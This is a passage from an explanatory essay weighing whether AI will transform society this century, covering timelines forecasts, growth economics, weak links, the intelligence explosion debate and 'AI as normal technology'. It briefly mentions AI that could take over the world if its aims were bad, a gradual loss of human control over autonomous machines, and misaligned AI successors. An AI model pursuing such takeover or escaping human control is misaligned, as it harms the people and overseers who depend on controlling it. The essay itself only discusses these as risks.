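*c* = *q* + (1 − *q*) × *r*.

Someone who gives language models no chance of leading to human-level AI but is 90 per cent confident of another route has *c* = 0.9. Someone who gives language models an even chance but sees little hope without them, say *r* = 0.1, has *c* = 0.55. The first person is more sceptical of language models but more confident that human-level AI will come.

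LeCun's stated timing fits the first pattern. In October 2024 he wrote on X that human-level AI would take several years, if not a decade, and might take much longer. That is close to Karpathy's date. He is less clear about how large the effects would be. In a 2024 interview with Lex Fridman, he compared AI's effect on people's knowledge and intelligence with that of the printing press, which changed religion, science and politics but took centuries. So LeCun is not a sceptic about human-level AI, but the comparison does not show whether he expects transformation by 2100.

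Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, is harder to classify. In *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022), he argued that neural networks, the kind of program behind language models, were unreliable and needed to be combined with explicit rules and symbols. Like LeCun's claim, this is about the route to AGI. He has also offered to bet against AGI by 2029, but that is about a date only three years away. Neither the essay nor the bet shows how much he thinks society would change once somebody had built the reliable hybrid he recommends, so he is best left unclassified.

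Someone can also think further breakthroughs are necessary without being a sceptic. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, expects AGI to need several, including continual learning, and people usually cite him as an optimist.

### How "long" came to mean ten years

Twenty years ago a forecast of AGI within a decade would have sounded wild. In *"Long" timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short* (2025), Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, describes how "timelines", or forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive, have shortened. Before ChatGPT, she recalls, people with "short timelines" thought that human-level AI might come in 10 or 20 years and that the world should start preparing. People with "long timelines" replied that there was no sign of it coming in the next 30 years and that preparing would be a waste of time. She mentions an 8,500-word post from 2016 defending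 a chance of more than 10 per cent that advanced AI would arrive by 2036, the same forecast that Karnofsky made that year.

Toner writes that by 2025, industry leaders and traditional sceptics had converged on forecasts of three to twenty years for human-level AI. Timelines now called "long" would often have counted as short in 2015. She says in the subtitle of her essay, on her site *Rising Tide*, that reaching human-level AI in the 2030s "should be jarring".

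Readers should therefore check both when someone wrote the word "sceptic" and whom they meant by it. A commenter on Toner's essay objected that the shift had happened only "in tech circles". Two months earlier, when somebody asked a room of computational physicists whether AI could soon replace them, they laughed, and one answered "not in our lifetimes". The commenter conceded that the physicists might not know the latest AI, but thought people in technology might equally underestimate physics. Toner's argument is also about AI's abilities rather than its effects, so someone like Carol could accept all of it.

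Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University, argues in *Broad Timelines* (Forethought, 2026) that people should stop choosing between short and long timelines and instead spread their probability over a wide range of dates. His first reason is that informed people disagree so much that anyone making a narrow forecast must be nearly certain that many equally informed people are wrong. His second is that most of those informed people have wide ranges themselves.

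One example is Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, whom many people associate with very short timelines. His single most likely year for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks is 2028, but he gives only a 27 per cent chance that it will have come by then. His median is 2030, and he gives a 10 per cent chance that it will take more than about 25 years. Ord imagines a policymaker summing this up as "you have no idea when it will happen", which he thinks would be less misleading than "four years".

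Ord forecasts the arrival of AI that could take over the world if its aims were bad and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. His own median is 2038, with an 80 per cent range from 3 to 100 years away, which implies a chance of nearly 90 per cent within a century. That makes him a hedged optimist, though the range does not show how he divides the remaining 10 per cent between "after 2126" and "never".

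Such forecasts cover a wide range of dates, which explains some apparent disagreements. Ord points out that a person worried about risk may say AI could transform the world within a few years, while a more conservative person says 10 to 20 years is more likely. Both statements are true on Ord's own distribution, but the first person is stressing what would matter most and the second what is most probable.

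Ord's argument from disagreement does depend on treating the experts as roughly equal and independent. Heads of AI companies have products to sell, and many forecasters read one another's work. This is a reason to give some forecasts less weight, but it doesn't show which narrow range of dates would be correct. One reply to Ord on the Effective Altruism Forum accepts his apparent thesis but argues that most people should still prepare for early dates, because work aimed at them does more good.

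In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in July 2026, Ord kept his median at 2038 and described another source of delay. Even a superintelligent system, when newly trained, might be like a brilliant graduate who is better than any other applicant for an entry-level job but not ready to run Apple. It would lack relationships, trust and experience of events that happen once a decade. Ord guessed that the gap between superintelligence and senior-level competence could last six months to 20 years, depending on the job. He noted that many copies could pool their experience, but none could have experience of events that had not happened yet.

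### Change that growth figures might miss

Other doubts concern the form of the change. Karpathy expects the world to become extremely foreign, but he also expects economic growth to stay at about 2 per cent a year. He says he looked for the effect of computers and mobile phones in the GDP figures and couldn't find it. The first iPhone had no App Store, and its later features spread too slowly to stand out from the steady growth. He thinks AI will also spread gradually and help growth continue at that rate.

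Patel replied that growth has not always been steady and that the industrial revolution raised the rate tenfold. Karpathy suspected him of assuming a sudden jump, a "God in a box" that can do everything. Patel answered that no such jump was needed. He said that someone looking closely at 1770 or 1870 would not have seen one decisive invention, yet the economy moved to a faster growth rate. Karpathy questioned the records from before the industrial revolution, but said he had no strong opinion and was "pretty willing to be convinced".

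Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, does not think Karpathy's position is defensible. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, he says that it partly denies the premise of AGI. The objection has some merit, because Karpathy defines AGI as a system that can do any economically valuable task at least as well as a person. When he predicts ordinary growth, he describes AI that does some things and fails at others, which falls short of that definition.

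Another of his remarks makes the forecast more reasonable. He would limit AGI, for now, to knowledge work that somebody could do from home, which he guesses is 10 to 20 per cent of the economy. Automating all of that work would raise output by at most 11 to 25 per cent, using the formula 1/(1 − *x*) for automating a share *x* of the economy. That adds roughly 1 to 2 percentage points to annual growth if it happens over ten years, and less than 1 point over thirty. If older sources of growth faded meanwhile, total growth could stay near 2 per cent. But the calculation leaves out any faster discovery in the rest of the economy, which Patel expects 10 billion extra minds to provide.

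Karpathy doubts that AI will transform economic growth, but he expects it to transform how people live and who is in control. A gradual loss of control over autonomous machines would be at least as large a change as the factory system. Because transformation does not have to show up in GDP, he belongs among the hedged optimists.

*The Jagged Boom*, a 2026 essay, presents a view that looks similar but is more modest. It predicts that growth will stay within historical norms until 2030 while welfare rises faster than GDP, and that AI will remain uneven, superhuman at some tasks and fragile at others. When asked for a map of the US states with an "R" in their names, a model that could write a working app left out North Carolina. A simple program that filters a list of state names would have got it right, but the model guessed and checked instead. As long as failures like this continue, somebody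 has to check the output, so AI changes jobs before it replaces the people who do them.

The gains the author expects include less paperwork, better medical triage, and self-driving cars that save people time and prevent crashes. GDP records little of this. A commuter who can sleep for an hour in the car is better off, but output may be no higher. The author calls the coming years "transformative" but compares them to a broader version of the internet boom, which falls short of transformation on Karnofsky's scale.

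The essay includes an offer to bet that US growth will average no more than 5 per cent a year from 2027 to 2029. The author would still win if growth averaged 4.5 per cent, more than double the usual rate. The forecast also stops at 2030, so someone who expects transformation in 2045 could agree with all of it. It shows firm doubt about transformation this decade but does not show whether the author is sceptical about the century.

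The sociologically minded version of form doubt comes from Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, published in *Science* in March 2025, they argue that a large model is best understood as a new way for people to use information that others have accumulated, and that it is a mistake to treat it as an intelligent agent. They compare large models with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which also collect what many people know and reorganise it for others. A market price, for instance, summarises the plans of thousands of buyers and sellers.

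Few historians could describe the modern world without print, markets or bureaucracy, so comparing AI models to them is less deflationary than it sounds. But print did not make people much richer for centuries, and the effects of a cultural technology depend on the institutions that grow up around it. The comparison is therefore compatible with a change as large as the industrial revolution or a much smaller one. Farrell and colleagues use it to explain what models are, and it includes no date or probability.

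The cultural account of language models does not rule out AGI either. Karpathy describes them in a similar way, as "ghosts" that imitate what people have put on the internet and whose knowledge is a hazy recollection of those documents. He still expects AGI, because he thinks training also produces an ability to solve problems, which researchers could separate from the memorised facts. The recent success of coding agents gives his view some support, since a program that works through a long task by itself is harder to compare with a library. Defenders of the cultural account could answer that people have recorded their methods more fully in programming than in any other field. Progress on work that people have rarely written down would be better evidence for deciding between the two views.

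### "Ten years away" for ever

In 2025 Karpathy said AGI was ten years away. If he says the same in 2035 and 2045, his forecast will never fail, and it is hard to see how his view would differ from the view that AGI will never come.

AI researchers have given people reason to be suspicious of their predictions. Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, predicted in 1965 that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 predictions of human-level AI from the preceding decades. More than a third placed it 15 to 25 years after the prediction. That range is convenient for forecasters because it is close enough to interest people but too far away for anyone to demand the result soon.

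More recent forecasts, by contrast, have tended to move earlier. In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed AI researchers, whose combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2061. The date had hardly changed by the 2022 survey, but in 2023 it moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, as 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reports. The researchers surveyed in 2022 also expected AI to be able to write simple Python code in about 2027, but it could do so by 2024 at the latest. On the forecasting site Metaculus, AGI was forecast to be 50 years away in 2020, and by February 2026 the median date was 2033.

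Forecasts have also moved later, but not steadily. The Metaculus date moved two years later in the twelve months before February 2026. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, recalls recording a video about why so many experts' timelines had lengthened, and finding that they had shortened again by the time he published it. "Always twenty years away" therefore no longer describes their forecasts, though this doesn't prove that the new dates are right, since forecasters can all be too impressed by the same successes.

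A forecaster can keep saying that transformation is "ten years away" without contradicting herself. Suppose she starts out 95 per cent sure that it will come eventually, and thinks that, if it is coming, each decade that begins without it has an even chance of bringing it. Her median date, assuming it is coming, stays ten years off however long she waits. But her confidence that it is coming at all should fall, because each decade that passes without it halves the odds.

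| Quiet decades so far | Chance that it ever comes | Chance that it comes in the next ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 48% |
| 1 | 90% | 45% |
| 3 | 70% | 35% |
| 5 | 37% | 19% |

After one quiet decade she has learned little, but after five she should think that it will probably never happen. If she still says 95 per cent then, she is making the error the objection describes.

As with Anna and Ben, the size of the fall depends on the original forecast. Someone with Ord's numbers who saw no transformation by 2038 would still give it an 80 per cent chance by 2126. But Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in February 2025 that AI resembling "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" would almost certainly exist by 2030. If it doesn't, he will have to question the reasoning behind his forecast rather than just postpone the date by five years.

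A delay caused by a shortage of power stations should push back only the forecast date, but if vast spending on one obstacle brings no progress, the estimated chance of ever reaching the capability should fall too. If models learned on the job by 2032 and economic growth were still 2 per cent twenty years later, Patel would have to lower his estimate of AI's effects instead.

Self-driving cars show that a technology can be long delayed and still arrive. Karpathy recounts that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University had a truck driving itself in 1986, and that he took a faultless ride in an early Waymo in 2014. He then spent five years at Tesla working on successive "nines" of reliability (99%, 99.9% and so on). Thousands of cars now drive themselves, although he thinks the work is far from finished. Observers could distinguish the delay from a dead end because failures became rarer. However,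 this is only one example, and a technology that never arrived would also have had promising demonstrations.

Progress towards AGI is harder to interpret because nobody knows how much is left. Ord observes that AI keeps going from poor to nearly perfect scores on each new benchmark, but there might be one more layer of ability to master or ten. When researchers beat a benchmark and then discover another obstacle, they have evidence both that they can overcome obstacles and that there were more of them than they thought.

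The next ten years may also be more informative than the ten after them. Companies have increased the computing power behind AI very quickly, partly by spending more and by taking over chips and factories that served other purposes. They can't do that indefinitely, so Patel expects progress to slow after 2030. According to the summary of Ord's interview, better algorithms alone may not be enough if scaling has not produced extremely powerful AI by the early or mid-2030s. If little happened in the next decade, the years with the highest chance of success would have passed, so the expected date of transformation should move later by much more than ten years, and its chance of happening by 2100 should fall considerably.

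A forecaster can make postponement easier to judge by naming intermediate steps. Patel does this with his two dates, since anyone will be able to see in 2028 whether AI can prepare a tax return unaided. Karpathy named the abilities that agents lacked in 2025. Suppose he says "ten years" again in 2035. If agents have acquired those abilities by then and AGI is still ten years off, he was wrong about what was missing. Otherwise, he will need to explain why he still thinks the problems are tractable.

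## Which positions hold that transformation is unlikely?

Karpathy and Patel expect AI to change the world, but later than enthusiasts do. Other writers give reasons to think it may never do so. Some, like Dan, argue that AI will not become capable enough. Others agree with Carol that even very capable AI would have modest effects.

### Can AI keep making itself smarter?

In the 1960s the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at all intellectual work would also be better at designing machines. It would build a better successor, which would build a still better one, leading to an "intelligence explosion". In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) argues that nobody has given good grounds for expecting this. The hypothesis he rejects is that AI's general intelligence will grow faster and faster until AI is several orders of magnitude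 (powers of ten) more intelligent than the average person and controls humanity's future.

Ordinary exponential growth is too slow for most versions of this hypothesis. If intelligence rose by 2 per cent a year, it would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold, and even if it doubled every two years, it would take 20 years. Defenders therefore tend to assume hyperbolic growth, which reaches infinity on a definite date. In a model by Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

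Thorstad thinks such a claim needs very strong evidence, and he expects growth to slow, partly because good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easiest fish are caught first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs. By the 2000s, the same amount produced less than one. Chip makers kept up Moore's law, the doubling of hardware capacity every two years, from 1971 to 2014, but their research became eighteen times less productive, so they needed far more labour and money. AIs doing research would face the same problem, because the easy discoveries run out no matter who makes them.

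Bottlenecks would also slow progress. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of an algorithm's steps without limit but cannot speed up the rest, the algorithm runs at most ten times faster. Better hardware requires mines, factories and power stations, which take time to build. The transistors in the best chips are also already only about ten atoms across.

Thorstad argues that ability grows much more slowly than computing power. Exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in chess and Go ratings, weather prediction and protein folding. The best chips had 33 million times as many transistors in 2022 as in 1972, but few people would say that computers had become 33 million times more intelligent.

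The philosopher David Chalmers defended the hypothesis by arguing that more intelligent designers build proportionately more intelligent systems. His example was Alan Turing, who was only modestly more intelligent than an average person but could design a computer when the average person could not. Thorstad replies that one example from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, cannot show that returns will stay high through many rounds of improvement. He mentions a 1960 model that extrapolated the growth of world population and predicted that the population would become infinite by 2026.

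### Is the feedback strong enough?

The best reply to Thorstad accepts that ideas get harder to find, but adds that better AI also supplies more research effort. The question is then whether the extra effort outweighs the extra difficulty. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) works out how strong the feedback from better AI to AI research would have to be for acceleration to be self-sustaining, meaning that AI progress would keep speeding up even with no further growth in human staff or computing power.

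Suppose researchers find algorithms that need 2.7 times less computing to reach the same ability. (The number is the constant *e*, which simplifies the arithmetic.) Three links determine what happens next:

1. The better algorithms raise a new model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, by about 6.5 points.
2. Each point raises research effort by some percentage, which nobody has measured well.
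3. The extra effort improves the algorithms again. Both research effort and algorithmic efficiency have roughly tripled each year, so Cunningham and colleagues assume that the two rise in proportion.

The loop sustains itself if it returns at least the improvement it started with. That requires each point on the index to raise research effort by 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent. The third step already allows for ideas getting harder to find, because researchers have needed more and more effort to keep algorithms improving at a steady rate.

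To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues start from February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding agent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Between the two releases, Anthropic engineers said in a survey that AI had made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points works out to 9 per cent per point, well below the threshold, and Cunningham and colleagues think even that figure is very likely too high.

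So the available data favour Thorstad for now, but not by a comfortable margin. The 9 per cent is an average, and Cunningham and colleagues believe the gain per point is rising. If the whole fourfold gain had come during the last eight points, it would have averaged 19 per cent a point, above the threshold. Two of these researchers write in a note for METR (2026) that they "cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration".

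Fast progress alone would not prove them right to worry. In the simplest model in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), more productive research speeds up progress without changing whether each improvement leads to a larger one. Toby Ord supports Thorstad's doubts about hyperbolic growth in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), showing that AI could approach infinite ability on a definite date only if the time needed for each round of improvement shrank rapidly towards zero. He adds that growth can be faster than exponential without behaving like this, a possibility he thinks people have neglected.

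*AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* raises a different objection. People cannot yet reliably build AI that shares their goals, and an AI designing a more capable successor would face the same problem, so it might have good reason not to build one. This is a reason to think an intelligence explosion less likely, but people already face this problem and are building more capable AI anyway.

Thorstad said that nobody had produced a plausible measure of intelligence that grew exponentially. Events since 2024 have weakened that point, because the length of task that AI can complete is at least a candidate. *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, 2026) says this length doubles roughly every four months, or eightfold a year. Cunningham and colleagues say the computing used in training grows four- to fivefold a year, so on this measure ability has grown faster than hardware. But if algorithms also become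 three times as efficient each year, effective computing grows 12- to 15-fold, which is faster than task length has grown. It is also doubtful that a system that can do tasks eight times as long is eight times as intelligent.

Thorstad himself suggested the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles that tests how efficiently a system learns new skills, as a possible measure of intelligence. People can solve every environment in the latest version, ARC-AGI-3. The best AI scored about 0.5 per cent when that version came out in March 2026. The ARC Prize Foundation (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, reports that Astra scored 62.7 per cent in September with the foundation's standard software, and 99.9 per cent with software that used OpenAI's features for managing context.

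This is very rapid progress, but it hardly affects Thorstad's main argument. He granted from the start that AI might approach human intelligence. A test on which people score 100 per cent cannot show whether AI will become a thousand times more intelligent than people.

For the same reason, his argument does not make transformation unlikely. AI that merely equalled people, and cost less to employ, could change society as much as the industrial revolution did. Thorstad says in a footnote that weaker economic claims are contentious but deserve serious consideration. His argument also concerns the speed of growth more than its eventual size. Doubling every two years would be too slow for an explosion, but it would still increase intelligence a thousandfold in two decades. Anyone who doubts that AI will transform society this century therefore has to argue that even this rate could not last.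 Thorstad is clearly a sceptic about the singularity, but someone could accept his whole argument and still be a hedged optimist about transformation.

### Do people misdescribe what AI can do?

Emily Bender, a linguist, and Alex Hanna, a sociologist, reject the claim that AI is approaching human intelligence. In *The AI Con* (2025), they argue that "artificial intelligence" is a marketing term for a mix of technologies, and that chatbots are machines for producing plausible-looking text. On this view, forecasts based on how well these systems "understand" or "reason" rest on a mistake.

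Bender and Alexander Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, explained the mistake with a story about an octopus. Two people stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. An octopus taps the cable, learns which words tend to follow which, and starts to answer in place of one of them. Its small talk convinces the other person because she supplies the meaning herself. Then a bear attacks her, and she asks how to make a weapon from some sticks. The octopus has never seen a bear or a stick and cannot help her, because it has learned only the form of language and not what the words refer to.

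In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021), Bender and Hanna also argued, with Deborah Raji and colleagues, that no fixed set of questions can measure general ability. A high score shows that a system can answer those questions, but people report it as progress towards something much broader, such as understanding language.

The best reply is that a system can give a right answer whether or not it understands anything. Mathematics is a good test of this because a wrong answer stays wrong however generously it is read. On the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems, the best AI solved about 5 per cent in July 2025. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected set in September 2026 and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved. On 6 October OpenAI published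 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. Many include proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, but OpenAI warned that results without such proofs could contain errors.

These results are a serious problem for anyone who used the octopus story to predict what AI would be unable to do. A defender could reply that the story was about systems that learn only from text, whereas companies now also train models by rewarding correct solutions. The defender may then be able to keep the claim about meaning, but has to give up the forecast, since AI that can do mathematics without understanding it could still change the field.

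Bender and Hanna's criticism of tests has held up better. The research organisation Epoch AI had to correct FrontierMath because errors affected 42 per cent of its problems. Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores differ by 37 percentage points because the same model was run with different software around it, so neither score measures the model alone. Unlike mathematics, most work has no quick and cheap way to check every step.

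Bender and Hanna still expect AI to do harm. They think employers will use it to cut staff and make jobs worse, even where it does the work badly. Their arguments are about how people build and describe current systems, and would apply to the rest of the century only if later systems shared the same limits. The arguments don't give a probability of transformation by 2100.

### How does Acemoglu get 0.7 per cent?

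Carol's kind of scepticism does not depend on what AI understands. Its best-known numerical version comes from the economist Daron Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*. He uses a result called Hulten's theorem, which implies that a small improvement in some tasks raises the whole economy's productivity by

share of the economy those tasks make up × average fraction of their cost saved.

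Acemoglu fills in the two numbers in several steps:

1. Tyna Eloundou and colleagues had estimated which tasks AI could help with. Weighted by their value, these make up 19.9 per cent of the economy.
2. Automating a task may cost more than it saves. A study of computer vision by Maja Svanberg and colleagues suggests that firms could profitably automate 23 per cent of these tasks within ten years. That leaves 0.199 × 0.23, or 4.6 per cent of the economy.
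3. In experiments, AI saved about 40 per cent of the labour in professional writing and 14 per cent in customer service. The average is 27 per cent.
4. Labour accounts for a little over half the cost of the affected tasks, so the total saving is roughly 15 per cent.
5. The gain is therefore about 0.046 × 0.15, or 0.7 per cent.

In his draft of April 2024, Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise total factor productivity by 0.71 per cent in total over ten years, and the published version gives no more than 0.66 per cent. The economist Tyler Cowen, in Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), stressed that the draft's figure covers the whole decade, which works out at 0.07 percentage points a year, because he would have found 0.71 points a year plausible. Acemoglu then lowers the estimate further, to less than 0.55 per cent in the draft, because the experiments had tested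 tasks that are easy to learn and have clear measures of success. He expects AI to save less on tasks where the right decision depends on context.

Several of these inputs look low or out of date. The 23 per cent comes from computer vision, where a firm may have to build a separate system for each task, whereas one language model can do thousands of tasks. The experiments used chatbots from 2023 or earlier. But replacing these figures with much more generous ones does not change the result as much as one might expect:

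| Assumption | Share of the economy | Cost saved | Gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's approximate figures | 4.6% | 15% | 0.7% |
| Firms automate every task AI could help with | 19.9% | 15% | 3% |
| The saving also doubles | 19.9% | 30% | 6% |
| AI also reaches half the economy | 50% | 30% | 15% |

Even in the last row, the gain is only about 1.4 per cent a year. That would be extraordinary by the standards of recent decades, but it is far below Aschenbrenner's forecast of 30 per cent annual growth. So anyone who expects explosive growth has to think that AI's main effect will be something other than making existing tasks cheaper.

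*Contra Acemoglu on AI* makes this objection, arguing that Acemoglu claims to cover all of AI's effects on the economy but leaves out the most important ones. For example, if AI helped scientists make discoveries faster, productivity could keep rising at a higher rate, whereas a saving on existing tasks raises it only once. The essay suggests that even a modest change in how scientists do research could double productivity growth.

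Acemoglu's ten-year horizon gives him a partial defence, because discoveries take time to reach the economy. But someone could accept his estimate of 0.66 per cent for the decade and still expect research by AI to transform the economy in the 2040s. The estimate therefore supports doubt only about the decade, and we can't infer Acemoglu's view of the century from it.

Business surveys from 2026 broadly support Acemoglu's view so far. *The state of AI in 2026* (McKinsey, 2026) reports that 40 per cent of companies with revenue above a billion dollars were scaling up their use of AI agents, compared with 27 per cent a year earlier. But the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine-tenths reported no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over three years. On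 average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three years. This is more than twice Acemoglu's figure for ten years, although the executives may not mean total factor productivity and may be too hopeful.

### What do weak links hold back?

AI can be extremely good at some tasks and still add little to output if people have to do the others. Economists call the remaining tasks weak links, after the saying that a chain is only as strong as its weakest link. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Charles Jones of Stanford University (not the Ben Jones whose model Barak simplified) gives the example of computers, which invert matrices very quickly, although people still have to decide which matrix to invert. He notes that we each have about 100 million times as many transistors on our desks as people had in the 1970s, but we are not 100 million times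 more productive.

The size of the effect depends on how easily AI's work can replace human work. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is zero when two inputs are useful only in fixed proportions and gets larger as one becomes a better substitute for the other. Suppose a product needs equal contributions from AI and people, and the elasticity is 0.25. If AI supplies *a* times as much as before and people supply the same amount, output is multiplied by

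((*a*⁻³ + 1) / 2)^(−1/3).

Doubling AI's contribution raises output by 21 per cent. Increasing it tenfold, or even without limit, raises output by 26 per cent. If the product must then pass through a second stage that also needs human work, such as checking, AI can add at most 10 per cent. With a third stage, the maximum is about 5 per cent.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, looked for this pattern among more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared developers who adopted each of three kinds of AI tool (autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone) with similar developers in the same week a year earlier. With all three tools, developers produced about 17 times as many lines of code and 180 per cent more commits (bundles of related changes), but worked on only 50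 per cent more projects and released only 30 per cent more software.

The elasticity that best fits these results is 0.25. Demirer and colleagues think people are the bottleneck, because people still have to review the changes and prepare releases. People's limited attention may also be a bottleneck. The number of new apps has grown since mid-2025 in most of the four app marketplaces they studied, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not risen in any of the four. Demirer and colleagues cannot tell whether the extra apps are poor or users have not found them yet.

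Adopters chose to use the tools, so they may have differed from other developers in ways that the matching missed. The study also leaves out most of companies' internal software, and it counts releases without measuring their quality. Still, it is the best evidence for the weak-link argument, because it comes from the field where AI is most advanced. It also supports one of Acemoglu's older numbers. If developers put in the same effort and release 30 per cent more, each release takes 23 per cent less labour. That is close to the 27 per cent he assumed, even though AI's effect on the amount of code is many times larger.

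The evidence does not show that the bottleneck is permanent. Autocomplete alone raised releases by 10 per cent, a third of the increase from all three tools together. If future AI can review its own code reliably, people will no longer be the bottleneck at that stage.

### When would growth explode?

In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu ask what would happen if AI could do nearly all the work people do. They define explosive growth as about 30 per cent a year, roughly ten times the recent rate for the world economy. The main reason they find to expect such growth comes from ordinary growth theory.

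If an economy doubles its workers, machines and other inputs, it can roughly double its output with the same technology. But twice as many workers also make more discoveries, so output more than doubles. Before the industrial revolution this produced a feedback loop, in which more output fed more people, who had more ideas. The loop broke when richer families began to have fewer children. AI could restore it, because owners can turn profits directly into more AI workers.

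A second argument needs no new discoveries. Suppose the computer that does one person's job costs as much as it earns in a year, and its owner spends 30 per cent of the earnings on more computers. If we ignore wear and running costs, the AI workforce then grows by 30 per cent a year. Output can grow as fast only if there is enough useful work for the new AI workers and nothing else runs short. Erdil and Besiroglu add that automating many jobs within a short period could itself cause a burst of growth.

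They consider nine counterarguments, including regulation, physical bottlenecks and slow automation. They think most are unlikely to be decisive, but also conclude that high confidence in explosive growth is unjustified. Regulation is already an obstacle in practice. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition stopped at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

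Cunningham and colleagues also describe how AI could speed up AI research without transforming the economy. AI might improve rapidly at work that a computer can check, such as making algorithms faster, but remain poor at messier jobs. Coding and mathematics would then advance much faster than the rest of the economy. The results of September 2026 fit this description, but they would also fit the early part of a broader advance. They weaken the claim that AI cannot do difficult intellectual work. They do not weaken the weak-link argument, because the economy also depends on work such as building houses and looking after patients, which solving mathematics problems does not accomplish.

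Erdil and Besiroglu's conclusion is less opposed to the weak-link argument than it seems. They consider AI that has removed nearly all the weak links, and the weak-link argument explains why that may take a long time. Jones writes that growth will accelerate only after automation has removed the vast majority of weak links. Yet in the journal version of his essay, he calls AI probably "the most transformative technology of the modern era" and considers it distinctly possible that growth will accelerate. He also warns that the harm may come before the benefits, because damage to a single link can break a chain. For example, somebody could use AI that is superhuman at programming to attack the financial system.

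The disagreement about timing is large. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) builds a model of weak links from American data. According to Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk by Jones and Tonetti, about half of past growth came from automation. Automation helps because machines' productivity at a given task has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people's, so that over forty years their productivity relative to people more than triples.

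Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, reports that in the weak-link model, output is 4 per cent higher by 2040 and an explosion of growth might become detectable some time after 2100. Someone who accepted that forecast would be sceptical about transformation this century but not later. In the fastest scenario, however, which assumes that the pace of Moore's law spreads to everything, growth reaches 13 per cent a year by 2040, according to Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026). Bayesian Investor expects at least 30 per cent by then, because he thinks automation will come sooner than Jones assumes. The same model can therefore support either scepticism or hedged optimism about this century, depending on how quickly automation spreads.

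Weak links would rule out transformation only if a large share of work remained human for good. By Barak's formula, cutting the human share of tasks from a tenth to a hundredth would raise the limit on output from ten times today's level to a hundred times. Most of the gain comes from automating the last few tasks, so decades of modest growth could precede a very large change. Some work may always need people, because customers want a human nurse or musician, or voters want human judges. But a sceptic who relies on weak links has to explain why such work would make up about half of the total rather than a tenth, or why automating the rest would take more than a century.

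## Is "AI as normal technology" a sceptical view?

Weak links are one reason to expect AI's effects to come slowly. Another is that even when AI can do a task, people may need decades to build good products, learn to use them, and change how firms and laws work. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, of Princeton University, set out this view in a long essay, *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025). The title sounds sceptical, but the position is hard to classify because they expect AI to have very large effects yet reject most of the dramatic forecasts about it.

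Narayanan and Kapoor make three claims in "AI as Normal Technology". They describe current AI as a tool and think it is a mistake to treat it as something like a separate species. They predict that AI will remain a tool for the foreseeable future, with people and organisations mainly in control of it. They also think that people should treat AI as a technology they can and should keep control of, and that keeping control requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs. Someone could accept the description without the prediction. For example, they might agree that today's chatbots are tools but expect later systems to pursue aims of their own.

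Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as normal technologies and call both transformative, so "normal" here does not mean minor. They present their prediction as the median outcome and give no probabilities.

### From invention to diffusion

Narayanan and Kapoor begin their argument about speed by separating stages that people often conflate. A review in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, gives an example from law. Creating a new language model is invention, building a legal research tool with it is innovation, and persuading law firms to adopt the tool widely is diffusion. Narayanan and Kapoor further divide diffusion into early adoption, when individuals learn to use a product, and adaptation, when organisations and laws change to make the most of it. Narayanan's *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides based on the essay, gives a software example of each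 stage.

| Stage | Narayanan's example | What can slow it down |
|---|---|---|
| Invention of methods | Large language models | Computing costs, and data that only real-world use can provide |
| Innovation (products) | An AI code editor | Errors, and the need to design for each field separately |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | The time people take to learn and change habits |
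| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Law, regulation and the difficulty of reorganising institutions |

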